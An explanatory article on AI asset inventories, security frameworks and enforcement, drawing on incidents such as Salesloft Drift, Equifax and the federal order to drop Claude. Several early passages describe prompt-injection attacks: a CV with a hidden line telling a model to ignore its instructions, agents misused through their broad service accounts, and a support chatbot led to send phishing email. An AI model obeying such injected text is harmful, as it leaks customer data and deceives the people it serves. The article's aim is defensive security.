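# AI asset inventories and security standards for large language models, and whether they can be enforced

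## AI systems, inventories and security frameworks

An AI asset inventory is an organisation's list of its AI systems, recording where each one runs, who owns it, who uses it, what data it can reach and what it has permission to do. The practice comes from general computer security, where companies have long kept lists of their machines and programs. Security bodies now recommend that these lists include AI, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The recommendations usually appear in longer documents called frameworks, standards or checklists, most of which are voluntary. It is hard to say whether anyone can enforce them, partly because people use "enforce" to mean several things.

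### How language models get into a company

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of writing. Given some starting text (the prompt), the trained model predicts the most likely next token, which is a word or part of one, adds it to the end, and repeats. In a chatbot, software combines the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message into a prompt, and the model continues from there. An AI system is the model together with this software and its data connections and accounts. An attacker may be able to compromise the system through these other parts without touching the model.

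A hypothetical furniture retailer with 600 staff has put a support assistant on its website. When customers ask where their sofa is, the assistant looks up the order, answers and emails them a copy of the conversation. It can also issue small refunds. Language models can enter a company like this in four ways.

The retailer rents the model behind the assistant. Its website sends each conversation over the internet to the model's developer and receives a reply through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Every request includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill.

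Other models come inside software that the retailer already pays for. An update to its helpdesk program, for example, might add a button that summarises complaints, giving the retailer an AI feature it never decided to buy. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers AI inside other systems as well as stand-alone chatbots, whether built or bought.

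An analyst might also download a freely available model and run it on a company server to sort complaints by topic. After the download, there is no invoice and no traffic to an outside provider, so the finance department and the network team have little to notice. If nobody approved or listed the model, it is shadow AI, the usual term for AI tools and features that are used without the organisation's approval or are missing from its inventory. *A Zero Trust Approach to AI Asset Inventory* (Dalmet, 2026) describes developers and business units setting up such tools faster than security teams can check them.

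Finally, a model can arrive as an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts as well as producing text. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, stresses how far agents extend across a company's internal services, outside APIs and sensitive data. The retailer's assistant became an agent when someone gave it an account in the order database and the right to pay out refunds. It is also a rented model, so the four ways overlap, and an inventory that listed it only as "chatbot, rented" would omit the access that makes it dangerous.

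### How attackers get at them

Prompt injection is the weakness peculiar to language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may well follow the hidden instruction, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and only ever predicts the next token.

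Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form meant for a name or address. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can't run the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right source, or mark off the untrusted text, and both lower the odds of a successful attack. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what an injected model can do. A rule of thumb in the article is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. When the retailer's assistant handles a stranger's message, it should be able to do only what the company would let a stranger do.

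Few companies seem to build their assistants that way, and researchers who look keep finding ones that break the rule. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede describes a month of test attacks on two workplace agents in real use. Both could reach systems such as email and code repositories, and they carried out requests with the broad rights of their own service accounts when they should have used only the rights of the person asking. An employee with modest access could therefore use the agent's much wider access.

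Customer-support agents have the same problem, except that anyone on the internet can send them requests. The security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had presented as an example, connected it to a test copy of Salesforce (software in which companies keep their customer records) and attacked it. The agent disclosed complete records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. No real customer lost anything, and the researchers' own summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*, lists the flaw as fixed, meaning only that the injection they used no longer works. If David C is right that an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways, blocking one wording leaves the agent with the same access to the records.

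In 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that pays outside researchers to find security flaws, spent a few weekends testing support chatbots and earned over $50,000 in rewards. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, retells one of the tricks, which used the fact that many chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message so that the chatbot took the request for a customer's, then typed an instruction that led it to write and send what amounted to a phishing email from the company's trusted address. Intigriti's first-hand account, *Hacking AI customer service agents*, also covers ways to get around two-factor login checks. Sending a transcript hardly looks like a permission, and it would be easy to leave off a list of what the assistant can do.

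Anyone who steals the retailer's API key can use the model at the retailer's expense. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a finding by the security firm Bitsight that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC has warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and named illegal resellers of API access as one source of cheap models for attackers. Careless storage makes keys easier to steal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four large AI developers got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

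The largest of these cases involved a supplier, Salesloft, which makes a chat agent for sales teams called Drift. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce records using access tokens, credentials that let one piece of software act in another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) describes how an attacker obtained those tokens and used them from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 to copy large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. A week later it emerged that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to get into a few Google accounts, and Google's investigators told customers to treat every token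 connected to Drift as potentially compromised. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

The attackers needed only the tokens. They did not have to fool Drift's language model, and there was no flaw in Salesforce's core product. Of the four kinds of attack, only prompt injection is really new. Security teams were dealing with stolen credentials, excessive permissions and compromised suppliers long before websites had chatbots, which is a fair argument for extending the old security lists to AI instead of creating new ones.

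### What the words mean

The retailer's security manager begins with an inventory. One row describes the support assistant: the rented model behind it, the manager who answers for it, the order database it can query, its right to send email and issue refunds. (An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components inside a system, is a related but separate document.)

A control is a specific safeguard, such as a £100 limit on the refunds the assistant can make without a person's approval, or a rule that the API key must be changed every three months. A framework is an organised set of controls, or of the security outcomes that controls are meant to produce. The best-known example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, is a set of outcomes, one of which is that the organisation maintains an inventory of its software, services and systems. NIST (2024) doesn't prescribe a method, so the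 retailer could use a spreadsheet or expensive scanning software.

Strictly, a standard is a document from a recognised standards body that sets requirements or guidance, such as ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls. But people often use the word more loosely. *Master Your Security Foundation*, a page from the security software company Tenable, lists ISO/IEC 27002, the NIST framework and the CIS Controls in one table under the heading "Standard".

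Suppose a hotel chain wants to order 2,000 beds and asks how the retailer protects its data. The retailer can send an attestation, which is its own signed statement that it meets a requirement, or pay for certification, in which an outside body examines the company and states that it meets a standard. Certification costs more and should be worth more, but it isn't available for every document. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency doesn't certify anyone against its Cybersecurity Framework and has no plans to start, so a supplier's claim to have NIST certification for it would be false.

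A regulation is a rule with the force of law, which a public authority can back with penalties. Other texts are also binding if someone can impose a penalty or withhold a benefit for ignoring them, and voluntary otherwise. The same document can therefore be binding for some organizations and voluntary for others. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary for the retailer, because NIST is not a regulator, but a 2017 presidential order made it mandatory for US federal agencies. If the hotel chain writes the framework into its purchase contract, as some companies do with their suppliers, the retailer has to follow it or lose the sale.

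### Lists of machines first, then of AI

The CIS Controls began in 2008 as the SANS Top 20, a ranked list of defences drawn up by a consortium of companies, government agencies and individuals. CIS took over the list in 2015 and has since cut it from 20 controls to 18. Control 1 is an inventory of devices, covering everything from laptops to cloud servers. Control 2, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *Critical Security Controls v8.1*, is an inventory of software, intended to ensure that only authorised programs can run. Tenable's *CIS updates the 20 Critical Security Controls* notes that these two controls held the same places in earlier versions. NIST's framework first appeared in 2014, according to Management Solutions' *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, and it included inventories well before NIST began writing about chatbots.

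These documents were extended to cover AI. NIST has no immediate plans to rewrite the core of its framework for AI, which it treats as software that belongs in the existing software inventory. It has, however, been drafting a supplement. The December 2025 draft, as quoted in Covington's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* (2025), suggests listing models, APIs, keys and agents with their permissions. By spring 2026 the draft had drawn more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). OWASP, a volunteer group that works on software security, had already issued a checklist for company leaders, the *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024). CIS followed in April 2026 with guides that apply its controls to language models and agents. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models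 Companion Guide* (2026) acknowledges that the controls predate companies' reliance on generative AI and that security teams have to reinterpret them.

How much Control 2 needs reinterpreting depends on how the model entered the company. The model the analyst downloaded is a program on a company server, which is what Control 2 is meant to cover. A summarising button inside the helpdesk program is harder to cover, because the retailer authorised that program years ago and nothing new appears on the list of installed software. With a rented model, the developer can replace the version behind the API while the retailer's inventory entry stays the same. CIS counts such supplier-driven updates among the risks particular to language models. Even a complete list of programs would not show that the assistant can pay out refunds.

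### Four questions about enforcement

Suppose the hotel chain's contract requires the inventory to list every AI system at the retailer, with its owner and permissions. Whether this requirement can be enforced depends on four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

A missing inventory entry is a hard breach to spot, because the list looks complete without it. The hotel chain could study the retailer's inventory for a week without learning that the analyst's model exists. A £100 refund cap is much easier to check, because a tester can ask the assistant for £101 and see whether it grants the refund.

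Enforcement requires someone with the power to act. NIST has no such power over the retailer. The hotel chain can cancel its order, and a regulator could impose a fine if a law covered the matter. If the retailer's own managers know about the analyst's server, they can switch it off the same day.

The hotel chain has rooms to furnish by June, so it may well file the retailer's attestation and never read it. If nobody invokes a clause, both sides soon see it as optional.

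Improvements in security should be judged by security outcomes, meaning measured results such as fewer breaches or faster repairs, rather than by possession of a policy. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to measure whether the Cybersecurity Framework works. The Drift theft suggests why even a perfect inventory might disappoint. A company that had listed Drift correctly, with its owner and permissions, would still have lost its data, because the thief used access that the company had knowingly granted. The list would have helped afterwards, when Larsen and colleagues told customers to review everything connected to Drift and replace the credentials, because a company that already knows its connections can do this faster. It might also have helped beforehand, if somebody had read the entry and asked why a sales chatbot needed access to so much data. Asking that question doesn't require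 a contract or regulator, so security can improve without enforcement.

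## The argument that an unlisted AI system cannot be secured

The usual case for an AI asset inventory comes as a slogan, which Dalmet gives as "You cannot protect what you cannot see." Dalmet is writing about Zero Trust, a way of running a network in which nobody gets access just for being inside it and every request needs its own permission. Someone has to write those permissions, and nobody can write them for a model they have never heard of. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

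1. A targeted control, meaning one chosen for a particular system, can protect only systems that the people choosing the controls know about.
2. An AI system's exposure depends on where it runs, what data it can reach and who or what can call it, so different systems need different controls.
3. An AI system that is missing from the inventory therefore goes without the controls it needs, and stays exposed.

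The first step is nearly true by definition, but it concerns knowledge, and people can know about a system without listing it. The analyst who downloaded a model to sort the furniture retailer's complaints knows about it, and may have put a password on it and kept it off the internet, in which case the model is reasonably secure even though it is unlisted. Problems arise when the analyst changes jobs, or when someone publishes a flaw in the software that runs the model and the security team doesn't know whom to tell.

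The second step is stronger. Suppose the retailer runs two copies of the same downloaded model, one sorting complaints on an isolated server and the other answering the public with access to the order database. A stranger can't reach the isolated copy but can repeatedly try prompt injections on the public one. The model's name is almost no help in deciding which copy needs more care. Dalmet similarly compares a model trained on public marketing data with one trained further on confidential personnel records, which should require a stricter login. The protection needed also depends on who or what calls the model, including people, other programs and agents.

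The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. An unlisted system gets no targeted controls, but it is exposed only if general controls fail to protect it.

### Three objections

A company can protect systems it doesn't know about by setting good defaults. It can block every outbound connection except those to approved addresses, and start every new account with no permissions. The analyst's model then can't send the complaints to an unapproved address, even if the model is unlisted. Dalmet's own advice supports this objection more than it supports the slogan. By default, a new system in a Zero Trust network can't move freely between machines and has to get its keys from central services, which leaves a record that helps the security team notice it.

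But defaults work by blocking things, and most useful AI systems need exceptions. The retailer's support assistant is useful because it can read orders, send email and pay refunds. Each exception is a decision about one system, and whoever makes it ought to know what the system is for. Defaults also often can't distinguish between different uses of the same connection. If the retailer allows traffic to a model developer so that the assistant can work, an employee may be able to paste customer records into a personal account with the same developer. Similarly, the summarising button in the helpdesk program uses a connection that the retailer approved years ago.

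The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. An unlisted system with no special access may be safe enough if the defaults are good, but a system that someone has exempted from those defaults needs an inventory entry. A security team with limited time should probably list its agents and connected tools before trying to list every chatbot.

Another objection is that a list changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Arko-Adjei (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years*, argues that companies with technically sound frameworks keep having incidents because they designed their controls around compliance rather than how people work. The article is an opinion piece by a security consultant and gives no figures. It also argues that bans can backfire. Employees who find the approved tools too slow or restrictive use others privately, so a policy meant to reduce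 shadow AI may only make it harder to see.

Defenders of inventories can accept nearly all of this, since few of them think a list stops an attack by itself. But they also have to accept that staff won't declare a tool if doing so means losing it, and that the inventory will then look tidy because it is incomplete. Arko-Adjei recommends offering a usable approved alternative and treating a summary of meeting notes differently from an upload of client records.

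Finally, a detailed inventory would help an intruder. The thief in the Salesloft Drift case searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys, and a file naming every agent, its owner and its spending limit would save such a thief a lot of work. This risk is a good reason to guard the inventory, but a weak reason not to have one. An entry can give the place where a key is stored without containing the key, and few employees need to read the whole list. An organisation can also leave some entries out of the version it publishes. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* notes that these leave out national security uses and most research.

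### Would a complete inventory have helped?

Equifax, an American credit agency, lost the personal data of about 148 million people in 2017. That March, the makers of Apache Struts, free software for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. Attackers got in through the flaw in May and stayed until the end of July.

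A US Senate subcommittee, in *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019), found that the company had no complete inventory of its systems, although its own auditors had pointed this out in 2015. The developer who knew the company used Struts wasn't on the mailing list for vulnerability alerts, and the developer's manager, who was on the list, didn't forward the alert about Struts.

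A complete inventory would very probably have changed the result, because the security team could have called one person instead of emailing 400. Other measures would have helped too. The House oversight committee's report, *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), describes how the attackers found unencrypted passwords that opened dozens of other databases. An expired certificate had also stopped a device from inspecting encrypted traffic for many months, though keeping track of certificates is itself an inventory job. Tighter default permissions would have made the theft much smaller, whether or not anyone had listed the portal.

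Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a program by getting it to log a certain line of text. Log4j was very widely used, and many organisations couldn't say whether they had it because it was often inside a component of a product they had bought. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

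An inventory would have saved much of that time, but only if it listed the components inside each product. An ordinary list of installed programs would have shown the product's name but not Log4j. The usual attack made the victim's server fetch something from a machine the attacker controlled, so a default that blocked outbound connections made a server much harder to exploit, even if its owner had never heard of Log4j. The board also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. The 33,000 hours are therefore better evidence of the time lost by not having a list than of the harm done.

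An inventory would have helped the customers of Salesloft Drift less, because they had knowingly granted the access that the thief used. It would have helped mostly in the week before the misuse of Drift's email connection became known. A customer whose inventory showed that Drift could read email would have had reason to cut that connection as soon as Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens, though by then it may have been too late.

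The 2026 case involved Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies. One of its employees had independently signed up for a consumer AI office suite from Context.ai and connected it to a Google work account. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. According to the security firm Field Effect, Context.ai later concluded that the intruder had probably taken access tokens belonging to some consumer users, and had used one to enter the Vercel employee's account.

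From there the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and began going through customers' environment variables, the settings a hosted program reads when it runs, which often include API keys. The companies have confirmed these steps, according to Trend Micro, which lists the alleged sale of Vercel's data on a criminal forum as unverified. Vercel announced the breach on 19 April. One customer says OpenAI had already written on 10 April about a leaked API key, but nobody else has confirmed this.

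Listing the AI tool might not have stopped this incident, even though the tool was undeclared and the case seems to fit the slogan. Context.ai reached its conclusion about the tokens partly from information that Vercel gave it, so any warning in March would probably not have mentioned them. Vercel would have had to read the entry earlier, object to a consumer product having access to a work account, and disconnect it. Blocking outside apps by default would have been simpler. Google lets administrators stop these apps from connecting to work accounts until somebody approves them, and the setting covers products the administrator has never heard of.

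An inventory seems to help most when there is a warning before the attack. At Equifax, the flaw was public for two months before the break-in, and an inventory would have shown staff which systems had it. Stolen tokens come with no such warning, so an inventory helps against them mainly by prompting people to cut back access beforehand, which they can put off indefinitely.

### The order to stop using Claude

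A removal order is an explicit warning because it specifies what to look for and sets a deadline. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months to remove models already embedded in military platforms. The dispute was over contract terms, with Anthropic refusing to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanting to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

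The civilian agencies had published inventories of their AI uses for 2025, which could be checked against the order. FedScoop reviewed 20 of them and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called "almost certainly an undercount." Besides the excluded categories, some entries didn't name the model or its maker, and others may have named only the cloud company that supplied it. The Department of Veterans Affairs did better than most, listing a security tool from Andesite AI and adding that the tool accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud. Without that detail, a search of the inventory for "Claude" would have found nothing.

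The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, yet a spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products and had moved to alternatives easily. Supporters of the argument can point out that the published list missed these users. Opponents can reply that the omission doesn't seem to have slowed the removal, perhaps because the department had other records of who held accounts. It also helps that a programmer can swap one coding assistant for another in an afternoon.

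Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services immediately switched off the department's main Claude access, then asked the technology chiefs of its divisions to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. An organization can close a central account without an inventory, but it needs one to know beforehand what will break.

A federal judge in California paused the president's order on 26 March, so nobody will find out how complete the civilian search would have been. GSA, which arranges purchasing for much of the government, put Claude back on offer. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a judge later barred the administration from enforcing its measures against Anthropic, finding that they unconstitutionally punished protected speech. Agencies could still buy Claude under a discount deal in September, according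 to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Units could apply for an exemption if they had no viable alternative for work critical to national security, and CBS News reported that only Davies could grant one. Contractors had to certify full compliance. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), thought most suppliers would find that very hard, partly because they might not be able to tell whether their software included open-source code from Anthropic.

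Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and pushed the deadline back to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force's research laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, giving them until 1 August to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, and another month to remove them. The contractors reported on themselves, through an online form. As Breaking Defense points out, software companies build on one another's products so much that a user may not know which applications rely on Claude. If a contractor searched badly and reported no uses, its form would look the same as one from a contractor that had nothing to find.

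Removing even the known uses of Claude took time, because each integration has to come out separately and the replacement must pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, Scientific American explains. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Claude had been part of a Palantir system the Pentagon uses (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced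 Anthropic’s AI*), so Sankar was well placed to know about that system but also had good reason to play down any disruption.

None of these accounts shows that every use was found. Michael's 90% is a share of the work that the Pentagon knew about, so unreported uses are missing from both the 90% and the total. One official told Vincent about paying privately for Claude and using it at home to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether any of this was government work, but such a large difference in time makes Arko-Adjei's worry about private accounts seem reasonable.

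### Models with no account to close

Claude should have been one of the easier models to remove, because it had one developer and a department that wanted to stop using it could close its accounts. Closing accounts does not remove open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best of these are Chinese.

In April 2026, the chairs of two US House committees began investigating American companies that build on these models. They first sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In a report dated 20 November 2026, the chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

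This forecast comes from politicians who want restrictions now, and it won't hold equally for every company. Airbnb says it uses a limited number of Chinese models, and only through approved American service providers. If Airbnb knows which models it uses, it could presumably switch within months, as the Pentagon did for most of its classified work.

Cursor is a harder case. It built its product Composer 2 using Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If the furniture retailer's programmers use Cursor, the security manager might enter "Composer 2, American supplier" in the inventory. The entry would be correct, but a search of the inventory for Chinese models would miss it.

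## What an inventory records

The "Composer 2" entry fails because it has a single field for both the company that sold the product and the company that made the model inside it. If each company had its own field, a search for Chinese models would find the entry. Designing an inventory mostly means predicting which questions people will need answered quickly and giving each answer its own field.

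Singapore's financial regulator has proposed that financial institutions record each AI system's purpose, model type, data, dependencies, risk rating and validation status, among other things, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. Those fields would suit a risk committee, but a security manager also needs to know which accounts the system uses and what it can do with them, because an attacker who takes over the system gets that access.

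### The support assistant's entry

The furniture retailer's security manager might fill in the entry like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about their own orders; pay small refunds |
| Model and version | Rented chat model, fixed to the developer's September 2026 version |
| Suppliers | Model developer (the model); supplier X (the connector to the order database) |
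| Place of operation | Chat software on the retailer's cloud server; model on the developer's servers |
| Data read | Whatever customers type; customers' names, addresses and orders |
| Data written | Refunds; emails to customers, including chat transcripts |
| Human users | Anyone who visits the website |
| Software accounts | Model API (key 3); order connector (key 4); email account (key 5) |
| Tools | Look up an order; send an email; pay a refund |
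| Permissions | Any order; any email address, though the prompt says to use only the one on the order; refunds up to £100, a limit set in the payment software |
| Logs | All chats and tool calls, kept for 90 days |
| Next review | 1 February 2027, or sooner if anyone adds a tool |

The owner should be someone with the authority to switch the assistant off, listed by job title because a title stays accurate for longer than a name. A reviewer needs to know the assistant's purpose to judge its permissions. If the assistant is there to answer customers about their own orders, it has no reason to look up other customers' orders, but the entry shows that it has permission to do so.

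The permissions field should also separate limits enforced by software from instructions the model is only asked to follow. The payment software will block a £101 refund whatever the model produces, but the rule about email addresses is only a sentence in the prompt, so a successful prompt injection could get around it. If the manager had just written "emails customers, refunds up to £100", the two rules would look equally safe.

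Human users and software accounts need separate fields because the assistant takes requests from the users but acts with the accounts' permissions. In this entry, the users are strangers, but key 4 gives access to the whole order database. Beede and Zenity exploited the same kind of mismatch in their test attacks.

The version field is hard to fill in for a rented model. Some developers offer dated versions that stay fixed until the developer retires them, and if the organization uses one of these, the entry can give the version's date. Otherwise, the entry should record that the model is whichever version the developer is currently running, along with the date someone last checked.

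How long an organization should keep logs depends on how long it usually takes to learn of a breach. In the Salesloft Drift case, the thief began copying data twelve days before the companies revoked the tokens, so a customer that kept logs for only a week would by then have lost the first few days of records.

### Links between entries

One Friday afternoon, supplier X announces that an intruder has stolen access tokens for its connectors. The security manager now has to find out which systems reach customer records through supplier X. With nothing but one long row per system, this means reading every row and hoping that whoever wrote it mentioned who makes the connector. It is much easier if keys, connectors and data stores have entries of their own and each system's entry points to them. Joined together, the retailer's entries look like this:

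| System | Key | Connector | Data it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Key 4 | Order connector (supplier X) | Customer orders |
| Summarising button in the helpdesk program | Key 9 | Order connector (supplier X) | Customer orders |
| Stock forecaster | Key 6 | Stock connector (supplier X) | Product catalogue |
| Complaint sorter | None | None | File of customer complaints |

The manager starts with supplier X, which makes two connectors. The stock connector reaches only the product catalogue, so it can wait until Monday. The order connector reaches customer records, and the support assistant and the summarising button each have a key to it. Those are the two systems to turn off, and the same search has found the keys to cancel. The complaint sorter also reads customer data, but it can stay on because it doesn't go through supplier X.

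Keys need their own entries partly because they change more often than systems do. The retailer changes its keys every three months, while the assistant may run for years. A key can also remain valid after its system is retired. If the retailer drops the stock forecaster and deletes its row, key 6 still works until somebody cancels it, but the inventory no longer lists it. A key's entry should give its owner, its expiry date, what it gives access to and where the retailer stores it.

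Two systems use the order connector, so any change to what it can reach affects both. If the connector's details are recorded in each system's row, someone has to update every copy and will eventually miss one.

An agent's accounts and tools can change independently of its model. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* describes a product that separately lists agents, models and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to models through a shared protocol. For each asset, it gives the sensitivity of the data, the state of the security settings and the pattern of user access. Microsoft also sells an inventory covering cost and performance. The same agent can appear in both, so combining the two lists requires a shared identifier. Microsoft's page doesn't include keys among the asset types, though NIST's draft profile suggests listing them.

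A retailer with four AI systems can do all this in a spreadsheet with a tab for each kind of entry.

### From software parts lists to AI parts lists

The retailer's entry names the model but not what went into it, which a bill of materials would list. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. The US government published minimum contents for an SBOM in 2021. In July 2026, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, replaced that list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it wrote with 17 partner agencies.

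For each component, an SBOM gives the name, version, producer, licence, at least one standard identifier and a hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash. When somebody discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for that component, which many organisations couldn't do with Log4j. CISA also wants readers to be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them if the component isn't on the list. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete, so CISA asks whoever writes an SBOM to mark anything that is unknown or withheld.

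AI systems are software, but their behaviour depends on training data as much as on code, as Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIGen*. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) therefore keeps the SBOM's structure and adds descriptions of the models and the datasets used to train and test them, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary minimum list for AI with 50 elements in seven groups. The model group includes the producer, the version, the licence, the earlier model it came from, and a hash of the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The dataset group includes elements such as origin and sensitivity. The other groups cover the document itself, the system as a whole, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

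The retailer could fill in more of this for some models than for others. The analyst who downloaded the complaint sorter has the file and can compute the hash, then copy the rest from the model card, the description that publishers post alongside a model. The retailer never sees the weights of the rented model behind the support assistant, so under the G7 list the author should enter the hash as unknown. Nearly everything else would have to come from the developer.

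Programs can search an AIBOM only if it is in a format they can read. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation. A CycloneDX file starts with details about the file itself, such as its serial number and creation time, then lists components with their types, versions and hashes. For a model, the file can also include a model card with the datasets, training settings, limitations and ethical considerations. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields such as training settings, test scores and known limitations.

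### How a generator builds one

Filling in dozens of fields by hand is slow, and the answers go out of date with the next version of the model. AIGen, the tool that Pepe and colleagues built, fills in most of them automatically. Suppose the retailer's analyst retrains the complaint sorter on the company's own complaints and wants an AIBOM for the new version.

1. The analyst writes a configuration file that names the sources to search and the fields to fill.
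2. AIGen loads a module for each source. So far there are modules for MLflow (which keeps records of training runs), the code site GitHub, the data site Kaggle and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.
3. The modules collect the information. Each field has an order of preference, so if the first source has no licence, for example, AIGen tries the next. Settings and test scores come straight from MLflow. For fields that need prose, such as the model's limitations, a language model summarises the training code and documentation. It can run on the company's own machines, which keeps the code private.
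4. AIGen writes everything into an SPDX 3.0 file. Where the licence is unclear, it enters SPDX's standard value for making no claim.
5. AIGen checks the file against the standard and logs any missing required fields for a person to deal with.

Pepe and colleagues tried this on eight open-source projects, which produced 124 fields. They rated 59% of the fields perfect and 32% good, meaning that only minor details were missing. Fields taken from structured records such as MLflow's were consistently perfect. Fields written by the language model were usually accurate when the facts were in the files, but the model sometimes made things up. The limitations field often required knowledge that wasn't in the files.

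The test was small, and the tool's makers scored it themselves. They had also added MLflow to the projects' training scripts beforehand, so a company that never kept such records should expect worse results. The remaining 9% or so matters more than it may seem to, because an invented limitation looks exactly like a real one, while an empty field is a visible gap that someone can fill.

### How complete the lists are

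A generator can collect only what publishers have written down. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) reports how much they write down. The study ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on all 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of Hugging Face's 2.9 million public models.

The generator scores each AIBOM out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and multiplies the share of fields present in each by that category's weight. It then adds the results and deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

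| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

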